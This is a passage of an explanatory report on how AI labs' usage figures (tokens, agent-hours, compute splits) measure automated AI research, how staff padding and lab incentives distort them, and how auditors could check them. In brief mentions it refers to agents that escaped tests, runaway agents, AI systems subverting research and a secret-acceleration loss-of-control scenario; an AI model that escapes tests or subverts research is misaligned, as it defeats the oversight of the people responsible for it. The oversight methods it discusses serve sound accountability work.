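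Code per person agrees with the independent tests better than the table suggests once the economic models convert it into overall progress. Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas together turned the eightfold rise in code per person into overall progress at about 1.5 times the old pace. METR's figure is 1.9, or about 1.7 if AI is credited with 80% of the increase. The two estimates are close, given that one started from lines of code and the other from benchmark scores, but this may be partly luck, because the first depends heavily on Kwa's guess about how much time researchers spent coding. The code figures also stop in June, while METR's cover models that Anthropic built later.

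With Greenblatt's weights, a 12-fold uplift would make overall progress nearly three times as fast as before, which is at the top of the range METR would not find surprising. So the staff reports are too high if the simple formula is right, and about right if much of the extra work is going into harder problems, as Cotra supposes. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a large uplift on harder problems and a small one on easier problems produce the same trend in scores.

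The timing of these changes is informative, even though their size isn't. AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D tasks in February 2026, about four months after the faster trend began, so handing whole tasks to AI cannot have started the acceleration. But by the end of 2025, Claude already wrote most of the company's code, and output per person had reached 2.5 times its earlier level. If AI contributed to the acceleration in those first months, it did so mainly by writing code for people who still ran the research.

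## How can the figures be inflated, hidden or misread?

Token use at the labs rose far more than the pace of progress did, and some of those tokens may have served no purpose. During 2026, employees at several large technology companies gave AI agents pointless tasks to inflate their token counts, which their employers were tracking. Companies could also deliberately distort their figures by relabelling work or withholding unwelcome numbers. Readers can also honestly misinterpret an accurate figure, for example by taking a fall in tokens for a fall in automation. A lab may also honestly report a total that its own staff have padded.

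### Tokenmaxxing

The best-known case is Meta's. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that ranked the company's more than 85,000 employees by token use and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Some employees left agents working for hours just to raise their totals, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. The employee who built the leaderboard took it down two days after The Information, a technology news site, broke the story.

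Meta had also told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and changed its performance reviews to offer much larger bonuses. This gave staff a reason to look like heavy AI users, although Munis doesn't report that token counts were used in the reviews.

The Financial Times reported that employees at Amazon also ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard (summarised in Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. The company later withdrew the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

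Other accounts are anecdotes from individual engineers. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes an unnamed Microsoft engineer who asks AI questions that the documentation already answers and has it build prototypes only to throw them away. An engineer at Salesforce, which set a minimum expected spend, described colleagues who looked up each other's spending and aimed slightly above the average. In *Agentics / Tech Things*, theahura (2026) writes that a friend at Meta left two agents talking to each other all day. These anecdotes show ways people pad their use, but not how common the practice is.

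According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a reliable guide once people have a reason to push it up. Token counts track work fairly well as long as people use agents only when they need them. A target for token use weakens this connection because wasting tokens is easier than finding more useful work for the agents.

Different targets distort different statistics. People near the top of a leaderboard have the most reason to pad their usage, so leaderboards mostly inflate totals and the 90th percentile. A minimum like Salesforce's affects light users and can raise the median. Munis reports that OpenAI also has an employee leaderboard. Padding is therefore more likely to have affected OpenAI's agent running time and its $7,000-a-day figure for heavy users than its $600 median. OpenAI could check for padding by publishing the share of tokens that led to a merged code change, a completed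 experiment or a result that somebody used.

### How much of the use is padding?

The best measurement of inflated usage comes from outside the technology industry. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China whose staff had mostly ignored its new AI assistant. The company required about 5,000 of them to submit at least 200 queries a month, with fines for those who repeatedly fell short. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% either repeated one of the employee's earlier queries or had nothing to do with work. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% no more than 220. Activity surged as each month's deadline approached.

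The company later halved the target, and its branches adopted the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. The lower target cut the number of queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline. The change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The original mandate still had some benefit, because about 40% of employees first tried the assistant in the two months after it began.

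A salesperson who types questions to avoid a fine uses AI very differently from a researcher whose agents run overnight. Padding could be a larger share of use at a lab, because an agent can waste tokens for hours after a single instruction, or a smaller share, because most researchers there want to use agents anyway.

Padding would still explain little of the growth at OpenAI. If 31% of the median researcher's tokens were padding in June 2026 and none were in November 2025, the 56-fold rise would shrink to 39-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen only from 1.2 months to 1.3. Even if 90% of the June tokens were padding, useful tokens would have risen more than fivefold. Padding is a bigger problem for comparing two companies on the same date, because one may reward token use while the other doesn't.

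Some of the waste may have had a purpose. theahura argues that executives encouraged it to make reluctant senior engineers try the tools. A Meta engineer suggested to Gergely that the company wanted records of people working with agents, which it could use to train its next coding model. Both explanations are guesses. If the engineer is right, even pointless tasks contributed something to AI R&D, but by producing training data rather than by automating research.

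*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding people for independently verified tasks per unit of cost. In the paper's simulations, this made work with AI more efficient while largely preserving the amount of verified work. Such a reward would remove the reason to pad token use, but staff might respond by choosing tasks that are easy to finish and verify, so a lab would also need to track task difficulty. Measures work best in pairs when gaming one makes the other worse. Padding raises the token count but lowers the number of verified tasks per token, and choosing easy tasks raises that number but lowers the average difficulty.

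By the summer, many companies had begun to limit token use. Uber had spent its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, according to SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reports that Meta planned budgets, limits and automatic alerts for unusual spending. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had publicly praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens: "Keep doing it. No limit." But in an April memo, he told staff that token use alone does not show impact, according to The State of AI.

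These limits can instead make the figures too low. If a company caps spending, its token count may stop rising even though staff want to give agents more work. The number of people who reach the cap or ask for an exception would show whether this had happened.

### Why a lab might exaggerate or understate its automation

A lab has its own reasons to influence what its figures show, and they depend on the audience.

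| Audience | Likely distortion | Figures most exposed | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Overstatement | Agent-workdays per human workday; share of code AI writes | Share of tasks agents finish without help |
| Recruits | Overstatement | Agent spending by the heaviest users | Median spending |
| Customers | Overstatement | Agents' success rates; staff use of the lab's own products | Outside tests of the same models |
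| Regulators | Understatement | Share of research that AI leads; AI's part in major decisions | Records of how researchers spend their time |
| Rivals | Understatement or silence | Total compute and its division | Suppliers' accounts for the total; job logs for the division |

Labs that sell agents benefit when other companies believe heavy use is a sign of success. Tokenmaxxing boosted revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). OpenAI's June post about its employees' use of Codex was also good publicity for Codex. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results to attract customers and recruits, and to omit or selectively report weak ones. OpenAI's public deadline for an automated research intern also gave it an incentive to conclude that it had succeeded.

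There are also reasons to understate AI's role. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may play down AI's part in high-stakes decisions to protect their reputations. They also warn that results showing AI alone outperforming teams that include people could alarm the public about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

Regulation could make this motive much stronger. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI R&D. Labs that exceeded a threshold would get government incentives to move resources to safer research or to serving customers. A lab just above a threshold would benefit from reporting slightly less automation. Regulators could look for labs that cluster just below a threshold, much as employees in the Chinese study clustered at the 200-query target.

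A lab might need little effort to lower its reported level of automation. On Epoch AI's scale, it could move tasks from "fully autonomous" to "AI leads" by having someone approve the agents' finished work without reading it. Records of how long reviewers spent on each approval, and how often they rejected or changed anything, would expose this.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's share filing gave it a reason to look advanced, but its safety policy set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which gave it a reason to look slow. The filing was public, so the company couldn't easily tell investors one thing and regulators another. American law also makes companies liable for materially false statements in such filings, which is a reason to trust a number there more than the same number in a blog post.

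### How a lab could hide automated research

Press accounts of tokenmaxxing describe employees padding their own use, not labs falsifying the figures they publish. But a lab could hide much of its automation by relabeling compute. Suppose it uses 10 units of compute for research agents and 5 for evaluating models, but reports 6 of the agents' units as evaluation. Reported internal inference would fall from 10 to 4 and evaluation would rise from 5 to 11, while the total stayed the same. Compute per evaluated model would more than double, which would be suspicious unless the tests had become much longer. If the lab reported the 6 units as product work instead, compute per dollar of sales would rise.

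Work can also move to tools that the lab doesn't count. The gaps in OpenAI's tracking of coding agents are probably innocent, but a lab could deliberately create similar ones by giving researchers a new agent and leaving it out of the published count. Comparing the tokens recorded in each tool with the total that the lab's processors handled would reveal the missing use. If researchers used another company's models, that use would show up in the lab's payments to that company.

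Definitions can also change between reports. OpenAI's June figures describe the median active user in research, while its September figures describe the median member of the whole research organisation, so joining them into one series would be a mistake. If 60 people in an organisation of 100 used agents, the median active user would rank about 30th by usage and the median member about 50th, with much lower use. The change may have been sensible. A lab that changes measures can let readers check the effect by publishing the old and new ones together for at least one month.

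Selective publication is harder to spot because every published number may be true. In an example from IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its models improving faster with Mythos, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026. These results could both be correct, since they cover different tests and models, but a lab could choose to publish only the one that suited it. If the lab committed in advance to a list of measures and a date for each update, readers could easily see when a series was missing. OpenAI's reports do include some unflattering results, such as how often people had to intervene in agents' longer tasks.

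All these comparisons use information that the lab itself holds. They would catch careless or partial manipulation, but without an outside audit, a lab that falsified both measures in a pair could go undetected.

### How tokens can halve while AI does twice as much work

Accurate figures can mislead even when nobody games them. Suppose a lab switches its research agents to a new model between January and June. The new model succeeds more often, uses fewer tokens per attempt and writes faster, but costs more per token. The tasks are equally difficult in both months, and the token totals include failed attempts.

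| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks agents finish without help | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts per finished task | 3 | 1.25 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Total tokens | 6 billion | 3 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $10 |
| Value at API prices | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Tokens per agent-hour | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Agent-hours | 60,000 | 20,000 |

Agents do twice as much work in June as in January, but they use half as many tokens and run for a third of the time, while spending stays the same. An outsider who saw any of these three usage figures would conclude that automation had stalled or reversed. Counting finished tasks, sorted by difficulty and independently checked, would correct the mistake. Dividing tokens by finished tasks would then show why token use fell, since each task takes 1.5 million tokens in June, compared with 6 million in January.

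The measure that Xu and colleagues propose would also detect the improvement, because verified tasks per dollar double. But they would also double if the lab had kept the old model and halved its price. The measure tracks efficiency, so determining the extent of automation would also require the number of tasks and the share that people still do.

Total tokens are less likely to fall at a real lab than in this example, because people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper or better. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that agents tripled companies' AI bills even as prices per token fell sharply. Better efficiency would more often slow the growth in tokens, which an observer could easily mistake for slower automation.

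### Prices, rereading and idle agents

Dollar figures depend on the price the analyst uses. Meta's 60 trillion tokens would cost about $300 million at $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses for the top user. Gergely gives $900 million for the same tokens at Anthropic's API prices, and suggests discounts could have cut the bill to somewhere above $100 million.

OpenAI values its own research use at API prices that it sets itself. If it halved those prices, its researchers' reported spending would halve even if their work didn't change. An unreleased model has no public price, so OpenAI would have to choose one. Companies can also cut the cost of the same work by sending easy requests to cheaper models (model routing). Token counts broken down by model, or hours of processor time, would separate changes in price from changes in use.

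Repeated reading can inflate token counts enormously. A coding agent works in steps, and at each step the model receives the earlier conversation again. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000. Over *n* steps, the model reads:

20,000 × *n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens

If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of text, adds 2,000 at each step and rereads the whole conversation every time, it will have read 11.9 million tokens after 100 steps, although the conversation contains only 220,000 tokens of distinct text. After 200 steps it will have read 43.8 million, almost four times as many. Software can store the earlier text in processed form, so that rereading it takes much less computation, but a simple count still includes those tokens every time.

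Munis reports that OpenAI's heaviest user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March. Most of these were probably tokens that agents read, many of them repeatedly. To write that many at the speed of the agents that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the user would have needed more than 8,000 agents running all week. Separate counts of new input, stored input and output would remove the ambiguity. OpenAI's 56-fold figure avoids this problem because it covers only output.

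If a lab's running time includes hours that agents spend waiting, a low number of tokens per agent-hour would show it. A faulty agent that repeats the same failing step may still produce many tokens per hour, so finding it requires a record of whether the run succeeded. Shopify, an online-commerce company, cuts off an employee's access when daily spending spikes, then restores it if the employee meant to spend that much. Its head of engineering told Gergely that the system had caught runaway agents and uncovered bugs in the company's infrastructure.

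## Can anyone outside a lab check the figures?

Comparing a lab's records with one another works only if someone independent can inspect the originals. METR has come closest to inspecting them, but the public has seen little of the evidence it found most informative.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR started with less information. In May 2026, it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report.

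The autumn assessment went much deeper. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR says Anthropic offered measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of AI speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews. Brinsa reports that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a lab can use a model for research for months before the public hears of it, or without ever releasing it.

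Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores for them. It was also estimating how fast the models were improving, not recounting agents or tokens. Its report therefore doesn't confirm that Anthropic runs 30,000 agents or that AI leads 26% of the company's research tasks.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

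The last problem is the hardest to fix. A lab that falls out with METR can refuse access to all outside reviewers, whereas a listed company that falls out with its financial auditor has to hire another one because the law requires an audit.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor its three published measures, including the division of compute. If they can see the underlying job records, not just finished summaries, this would be a much better check on the usage figures than any so far.

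### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items it couldn't describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (the contribution from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

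The earlier October review had worse formal terms, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. But Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its Frontier Risk Report under a third arrangement. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company got a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

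The review subject to the broadest veto had nothing redacted, while the one with the deepest access lost most of its best evidence. A review of one risk report contains little that a rival could use, but an evaluator who has seen training measurements and forecasts could reveal much more. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a lab has been.

Anthropic said it withheld details to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research.

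The argument for secrecy is a serious one for some of the evidence. If METR had published how much each new training technique had helped, competitors would have known which ones to try. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly has a reason to want that kept secret, even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits. The argument is weaker for a total such as the compute used for experiments in a past quarter, which shows how much a lab tried but not what worked.

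Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. In future assessments, the evaluator could state for each redaction whether it agreed that publishing the material would help competitors. That would disclose nothing about the contents, and it would discourage a lab from using a good reason for one redaction to justify others.

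### The compute check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the company can't have been suppressing a finding. It might have expected one it wouldn't like, or found the work too slow or too sensitive.

METR was still at Anthropic when the company published its estimate that safety work used 6% of R&D compute. Without an outside check, the estimate depends on how Anthropic classified its own compute jobs.

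The check would have tested whether an outsider could follow Anthropic's job records and agree with its labels, though it would not have measured automation. A regulator would need the same records and similar skills to verify how much compute goes to research agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite the dropped check and the redactions as reasons to doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

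Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is writing in a personal capacity, objects more broadly to relying on evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because labs don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could verify. She also argues that opaque judgement is a bad basis for safety standards.

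Cotra's objection is about the risk of losing control of AI, and it applies to some figures drawn from usage data more than others. Two competent auditors with the same logs should agree on how many processor-hours a lab's coding agents used, but they might well disagree about how much of the lab's acceleration is due to AI, as METR's critics did. A trusted evaluator is a poor substitute for published evidence when the figure is an estimate of that second kind.

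### Checks that rely less on trust

The simplest way to check a lab's reported total compute is to compare it with its cloud suppliers' records. If the records showed 100,000 chips in use and the lab's report accounted for 92,000, the lab would have to explain the other 8,000. The records already exist, but a regulator would need them from every supplier, and would need a separate count for the lab's own data centres. Suppliers' records don't show whether a chip ran a research agent or handled customer requests.

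Software might recover some of that missing information from patterns in a chip's power use, memory and network traffic. Engineers would train a classifier on jobs whose purpose they knew, then apply it to the others. Large training runs should be fairly easy to recognise, but research agents look like customers' agents and may account for only a small share of all jobs. If they made up 1% of a lab's jobs and the classifier labelled 95% of jobs of every kind correctly, only about 16% of the jobs it labelled as research agents would be research agents, because there would be so many other jobs to mislabel.

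A classifier like this could still catch a lab that reported a huge training run as customer service, but it couldn't reliably count research agents, even if the lab didn't try to disguise them.

Another approach uses security features in the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes how modern processors and some AI chips can prove what software they are running, which is called remote attestation. A lab and a regulator could agree on a program that counts tokens and processor-hours, and the chip would confirm that nobody had altered it. Only some AI chips have these features today, and a lab could leave other chips out of the scheme, so attestation would have to come with an inventory of all the lab's hardware.

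The third approach is cryptographic. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that proves which model produced a given output. It works roughly like this:

1. The lab publishes a short code that fixes the exact model it will use. This is called a commitment.
2. The model answers a prompt in the usual way.
3. The lab computes a proof that the committed model produced that answer. FlashProve uses a kind of proof called a zkSNARK, which is short and can keep the model's internal numbers secret.
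4. Someone else checks the proof against the commitment.

The difficulty has been the third step. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing systems could take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose a lighter method. FlashProve is an open-source prototype with an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. ("MoE", or mixture of experts, is a common design in which only part of the model works on each token.)

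At that cost, nobody would prove every response, but an auditor wouldn't need to. Suppose 1% of the responses in a lab's log carry the wrong model's name. If the auditor picks 500 at random and demands a proof for each, the chance of catching at least one false entry is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

If the overhead is measured against the compute used for an ordinary response, the 500 proofs would take as much compute as 35,000 to 47,500 responses. A lab whose agents generate tens of millions of transcripts a week could easily spare that much. It would have to keep the prompts and outputs to produce the proofs later.

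Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules that limit how fast labs develop AI. For usage data, the proofs would be useful mainly for tying each logged token to a known model. An auditor could then estimate how much compute the tokens required, and a lab couldn't pass off work by a large unreleased model as work by a small one.

But the auditor can only sample responses that are in the log. If a lab left half its research agents out, every proof would still succeed. A proof also doesn't show what a response was for, so a lab could relabel research as evaluation without being detected. The cryptography would be most useful alongside a count of chips, since the logged responses should account for roughly all the inference the chips performed.

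None of this is ready for routine use across a lab. IFP wants a consortium of the US government and industry to organise hardware testbeds, prize competitions funded by philanthropists, and the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. An auditor checking a lab's agent use this year would therefore have to rely mostly on ordinary access to its records.

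### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

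A lab could comply with California's law, which requires a summary of risk, without stating how many tokens its agents generated or how it divided its compute. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents. It doesn't require token counts or a breakdown of compute either.

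The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation they used to train each one. The requirement doesn't cover the compute used for experiments or research agents. Developers who signed the accompanying code of practice also share safety reports with the EU's AI Office. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that model reports cover individual models at public release and don't describe how a lab organises its research or how much of that research agents do.

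It is debatable whether the EU law covers unreleased models. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An explanatory passage adds that the duties should not apply to a model a company uses only for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could say its research agents fit this description, but a regulator could reply that agents that help build a commercial model are essential to the product. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) describes a similar dispute, in which some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers the tests from which agents escaped.

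Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, and none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy outlet Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much the regulator might learn about automated research.

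| Proposal | Main source of information | What it could reveal about automated research |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers' safety frameworks and outside verification organisations | Little about amounts of use, unless the frameworks have to include them |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Possibly how a lab built the model, but much less about one that never leaves the lab |
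| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Potentially all the usage records, if the evaluators have a right to see them |

None of the provisions in the table directly requires labs to report token usage or how they divide their compute. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the access problem, because government evaluators would not need a lab's invitation. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and evaluators without agreed definitions would face the problem Cotra describes.

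### What labs might have to report

Proposals for new reporting rules disagree about which information matters most, as well as about who should see it.

| Proposal | What labs would report | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, March 2026 | Division of compute, capital share, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and incidents of AI systems subverting research | Governments, in confidence, possibly as industry totals |
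| IFP, August 2026 | Trends and risks in automated research, how labs manage them, and incidents | The public, partly under a new law |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | AI's share of research, oversight of agents, and division of compute | The public, with much more detail for evaluators |
| Apollo Research, November 2026 | Automation level of each kind of task, compute that agents can assign, decisions reserved for people, and tests of human review | Government, the public or both |

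The GovAI scheme would give the best information on how a lab spends its resources, and a government could ask for much of it fairly soon. Chan and colleagues also want outside organisations to build time-tracking software and design staff surveys, which would help labs collect comparable data on their staff.

Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, focus more on who makes decisions. They propose that a federal task force quickly write a minimum standard and update it later. The standard would flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, which a lab-wide average could hide. Independent or government assessors would examine what each lab reported.

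Their most useful idea for checking the figures is to plant mistakes. An assessor would slip flawed proposals from agents into the decisions that people are supposed to make, and count how often the people rejected them. US authorities test airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray feeds. The assessor knows the right answer in advance, so the result doesn't depend on the lab keeping honest logs.

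Such a test would also show how much of the supervision counted in Anthropic's automation index is real. If a lab's reviewers missed most planted mistakes, much of its supervised work would be autonomous in practice. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, so the real rate of missed mistakes could be higher than the test shows.

They would also time each step in dealing with a problem, from an agent's action to an automated warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, those steps took 15 minutes, three minutes and two and a half hours. If agent use grew tenfold and the total time rose from hours to days, a government would learn that people were losing track of the work, which the token count alone would not show.

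IFP's proposals put more weight on legislation and on the government's own expertise. IFP asks Congress for whistleblower protections and for at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Protecting whistleblowers is probably the simplest check on a lab that leaves agents out of its records, because an engineer who knows about the missing agents can report them without a cryptographic proof.

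The labs' own plans remain mostly voluntary. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their letter did not specify what labs would have to measure or disclose.

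### Should the figures be public?

The debate over METR's assessment is a good argument for publication. Within weeks, nostalgebraist, dprkay and Tadepalli had each questioned part of the analysis, working from what METR could publish. If METR had sent its report only to a government office, officials might have thought of these objections, but without outside help.

Confidential reporting lets a lab disclose more. A government could require every lab to use the same definitions and compare their monthly compute for agents, experiments and training without revealing any lab's plans to its rivals. This only helps if the office receiving the data has people who can understand it. The public would also have to trust officials instead of evaluators. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, which would give the evidence to elected politicians but might not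 make it available to anyone else.

Labs could publish some figures and share others privately. OpenAI has published how many agent-workdays it uses for each human workday, and Anthropic has published its estimated safety share for one week, so neither can easily argue that such figures are too sensitive to release regularly. Labs could publish them every month, along with the definitions and any changes to those definitions. Estimates of how much particular methods improved a model could go only to the government and to evaluators, because those details are the most likely to help a competitor.

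Exact compute totals are somewhat sensitive because rivals could learn from them how much a lab is able to try. Shares of the total and rounded figures reveal less. A lab might publish internal inference to the nearest five percentage points of R&D compute and give a regulator the exact number. But that rounding would hide a rise from 1% to 2%, so a lab whose agents still use little compute would need to round more finely.

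A lab could also let a regulator detect changes to its confidential records. Each month, the lab would send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its usage logs, a short code computed from the logs that reveals almost nothing about their contents. If the regulator demanded the logs a year later, it could recompute the code, which would no longer match if anyone had altered them. The method costs almost nothing and needs no new hardware, but it wouldn't detect records that were false when the lab first made them.

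## Would these data give early warning?

Accurate, well-checked records could still arrive too late to be useful. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company. Usage data would give early warning of this only if they changed before progress sped up sharply, changed by more than they do in an ordinary month, and reached someone who still had time to act. That time is what remains after two subtractions:

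time left = lead time − reporting delay − time to decide

Suppose agents take over research planning six months before progress speeds up sharply. If the lab publishes quarterly figures a month after each quarter ends, outsiders will learn of the change one to four months after it happens. A government that needs three months to agree on a response would then be ready somewhere between two months before the speed-up and one month after it.

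### Which measures move first?

Scores on capability tests should rise before labs automate their research, because a model has to be capable of research before a lab can hand research over to it. Chan and colleagues therefore treat these tests as leading indicators of automation. But labs often use new models internally before releasing them, so test results for public models may come months late. Tests on which models already score near the maximum give no warning.

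The share of long tasks that agents finish without help should also give early warning, and so should records of who decides what to research. A lab can't let agents run a whole project until they can do the parts of it without help.

Computers log tokens, running time, internal inference, merged code and experiments as the work happens, so these measures show AI use without delay. They could still rise before capabilities accelerate, because research takes months to pass through experiments and a training run into a finished model. In 2026 they gave little warning, because Anthropic's models were already improving faster months before AI led many of the company's research tasks. They may still give early warning of the next acceleration.

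Staff surveys also show automation as it happens, and a lab could run one in an afternoon. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff gave their estimate of a 12-fold gain by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Contracts for chips come years before anyone uses them, but they don't show what the chips will be used for. Chip sales give even less warning about a single lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A lab that suddenly wanted to run more agents could therefore rent existing chips from someone else.

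Capability scores and company accounts both show changes late. Scores lag because several models have to appear before anyone can tell a new trend from a lucky result. Suppose models used to gain one point a month on an index and now gain two, while individual scores scatter by about three points around the trend. Three months after the change, new models are only three points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. The gap takes six months to reach six points, twice the scatter.

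The real delay was longer, as it took about a year for the public to get good evidence of a lasting change. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September 2026, and the estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 came later.

Scores also show an acceleration without showing its cause. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models and well before agents could do much research. METR finds that the length of tasks models can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024. If both reflect the same event, the estimates differ by six months on its timing and by about a factor of two on its size.

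### How much can change between reports?

If a lab reports quarterly and its agent use doubles every month, each report will show an eightfold increase over the last, even if nothing unusual has happened. An increase would have to be much larger than eightfold to stand out, and it could go unreported for up to three months.

Reports also lag behind the activity they describe. The table shows how old the newest data were when several 2026 disclosures came out, and how much agent use would have grown by then if it had doubled every month.

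| Disclosure | Newest data | Publication | Delay | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 29 October | 5 November | 1 week | 1.2-fold |
| OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Mid-August | 6 September | 3 weeks | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic's August risk report | 15 July | 14 August | 1 month | 2-fold |
| Anthropic's compute allocation | 20 July | 17 September | 2 months | 4-fold |
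| Anthropic's first share filing | 30 June | 26 October | 4 months | 15-fold |
| Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's chips | End of 2025 | September | Over 8 months | Over 250-fold |

The delay keeps growing until the next report. OpenAI's three reports on its agents came out 73 days apart, on 25 June, 6 September and 18 November. On 17 November, the newest public ratio of agent time to human time was three months old. If the ratio had doubled every month, it would have been almost nine times as high by then. It actually rose by 84%, so the delay did little harm that autumn, but it would do the most harm during a sharp acceleration.

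Leaks can provide figures sooner than official accounts, but nobody can count on them happening. Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on figures that The Information reported in December 2025.

If labs reported monthly, with a delay of a week or two, usage would about double between reports at the fastest growth rates seen so far. Labs already log the data continuously, so most of the extra work would be checking and explaining the numbers.

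### How much should a jump in tokens change an observer's mind?

A lab's token use can jump because the lab has automated much of its research, or because prices have fallen or staff have a new model or are competing on a leaderboard. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much these other causes matter. The numbers in this example are invented.

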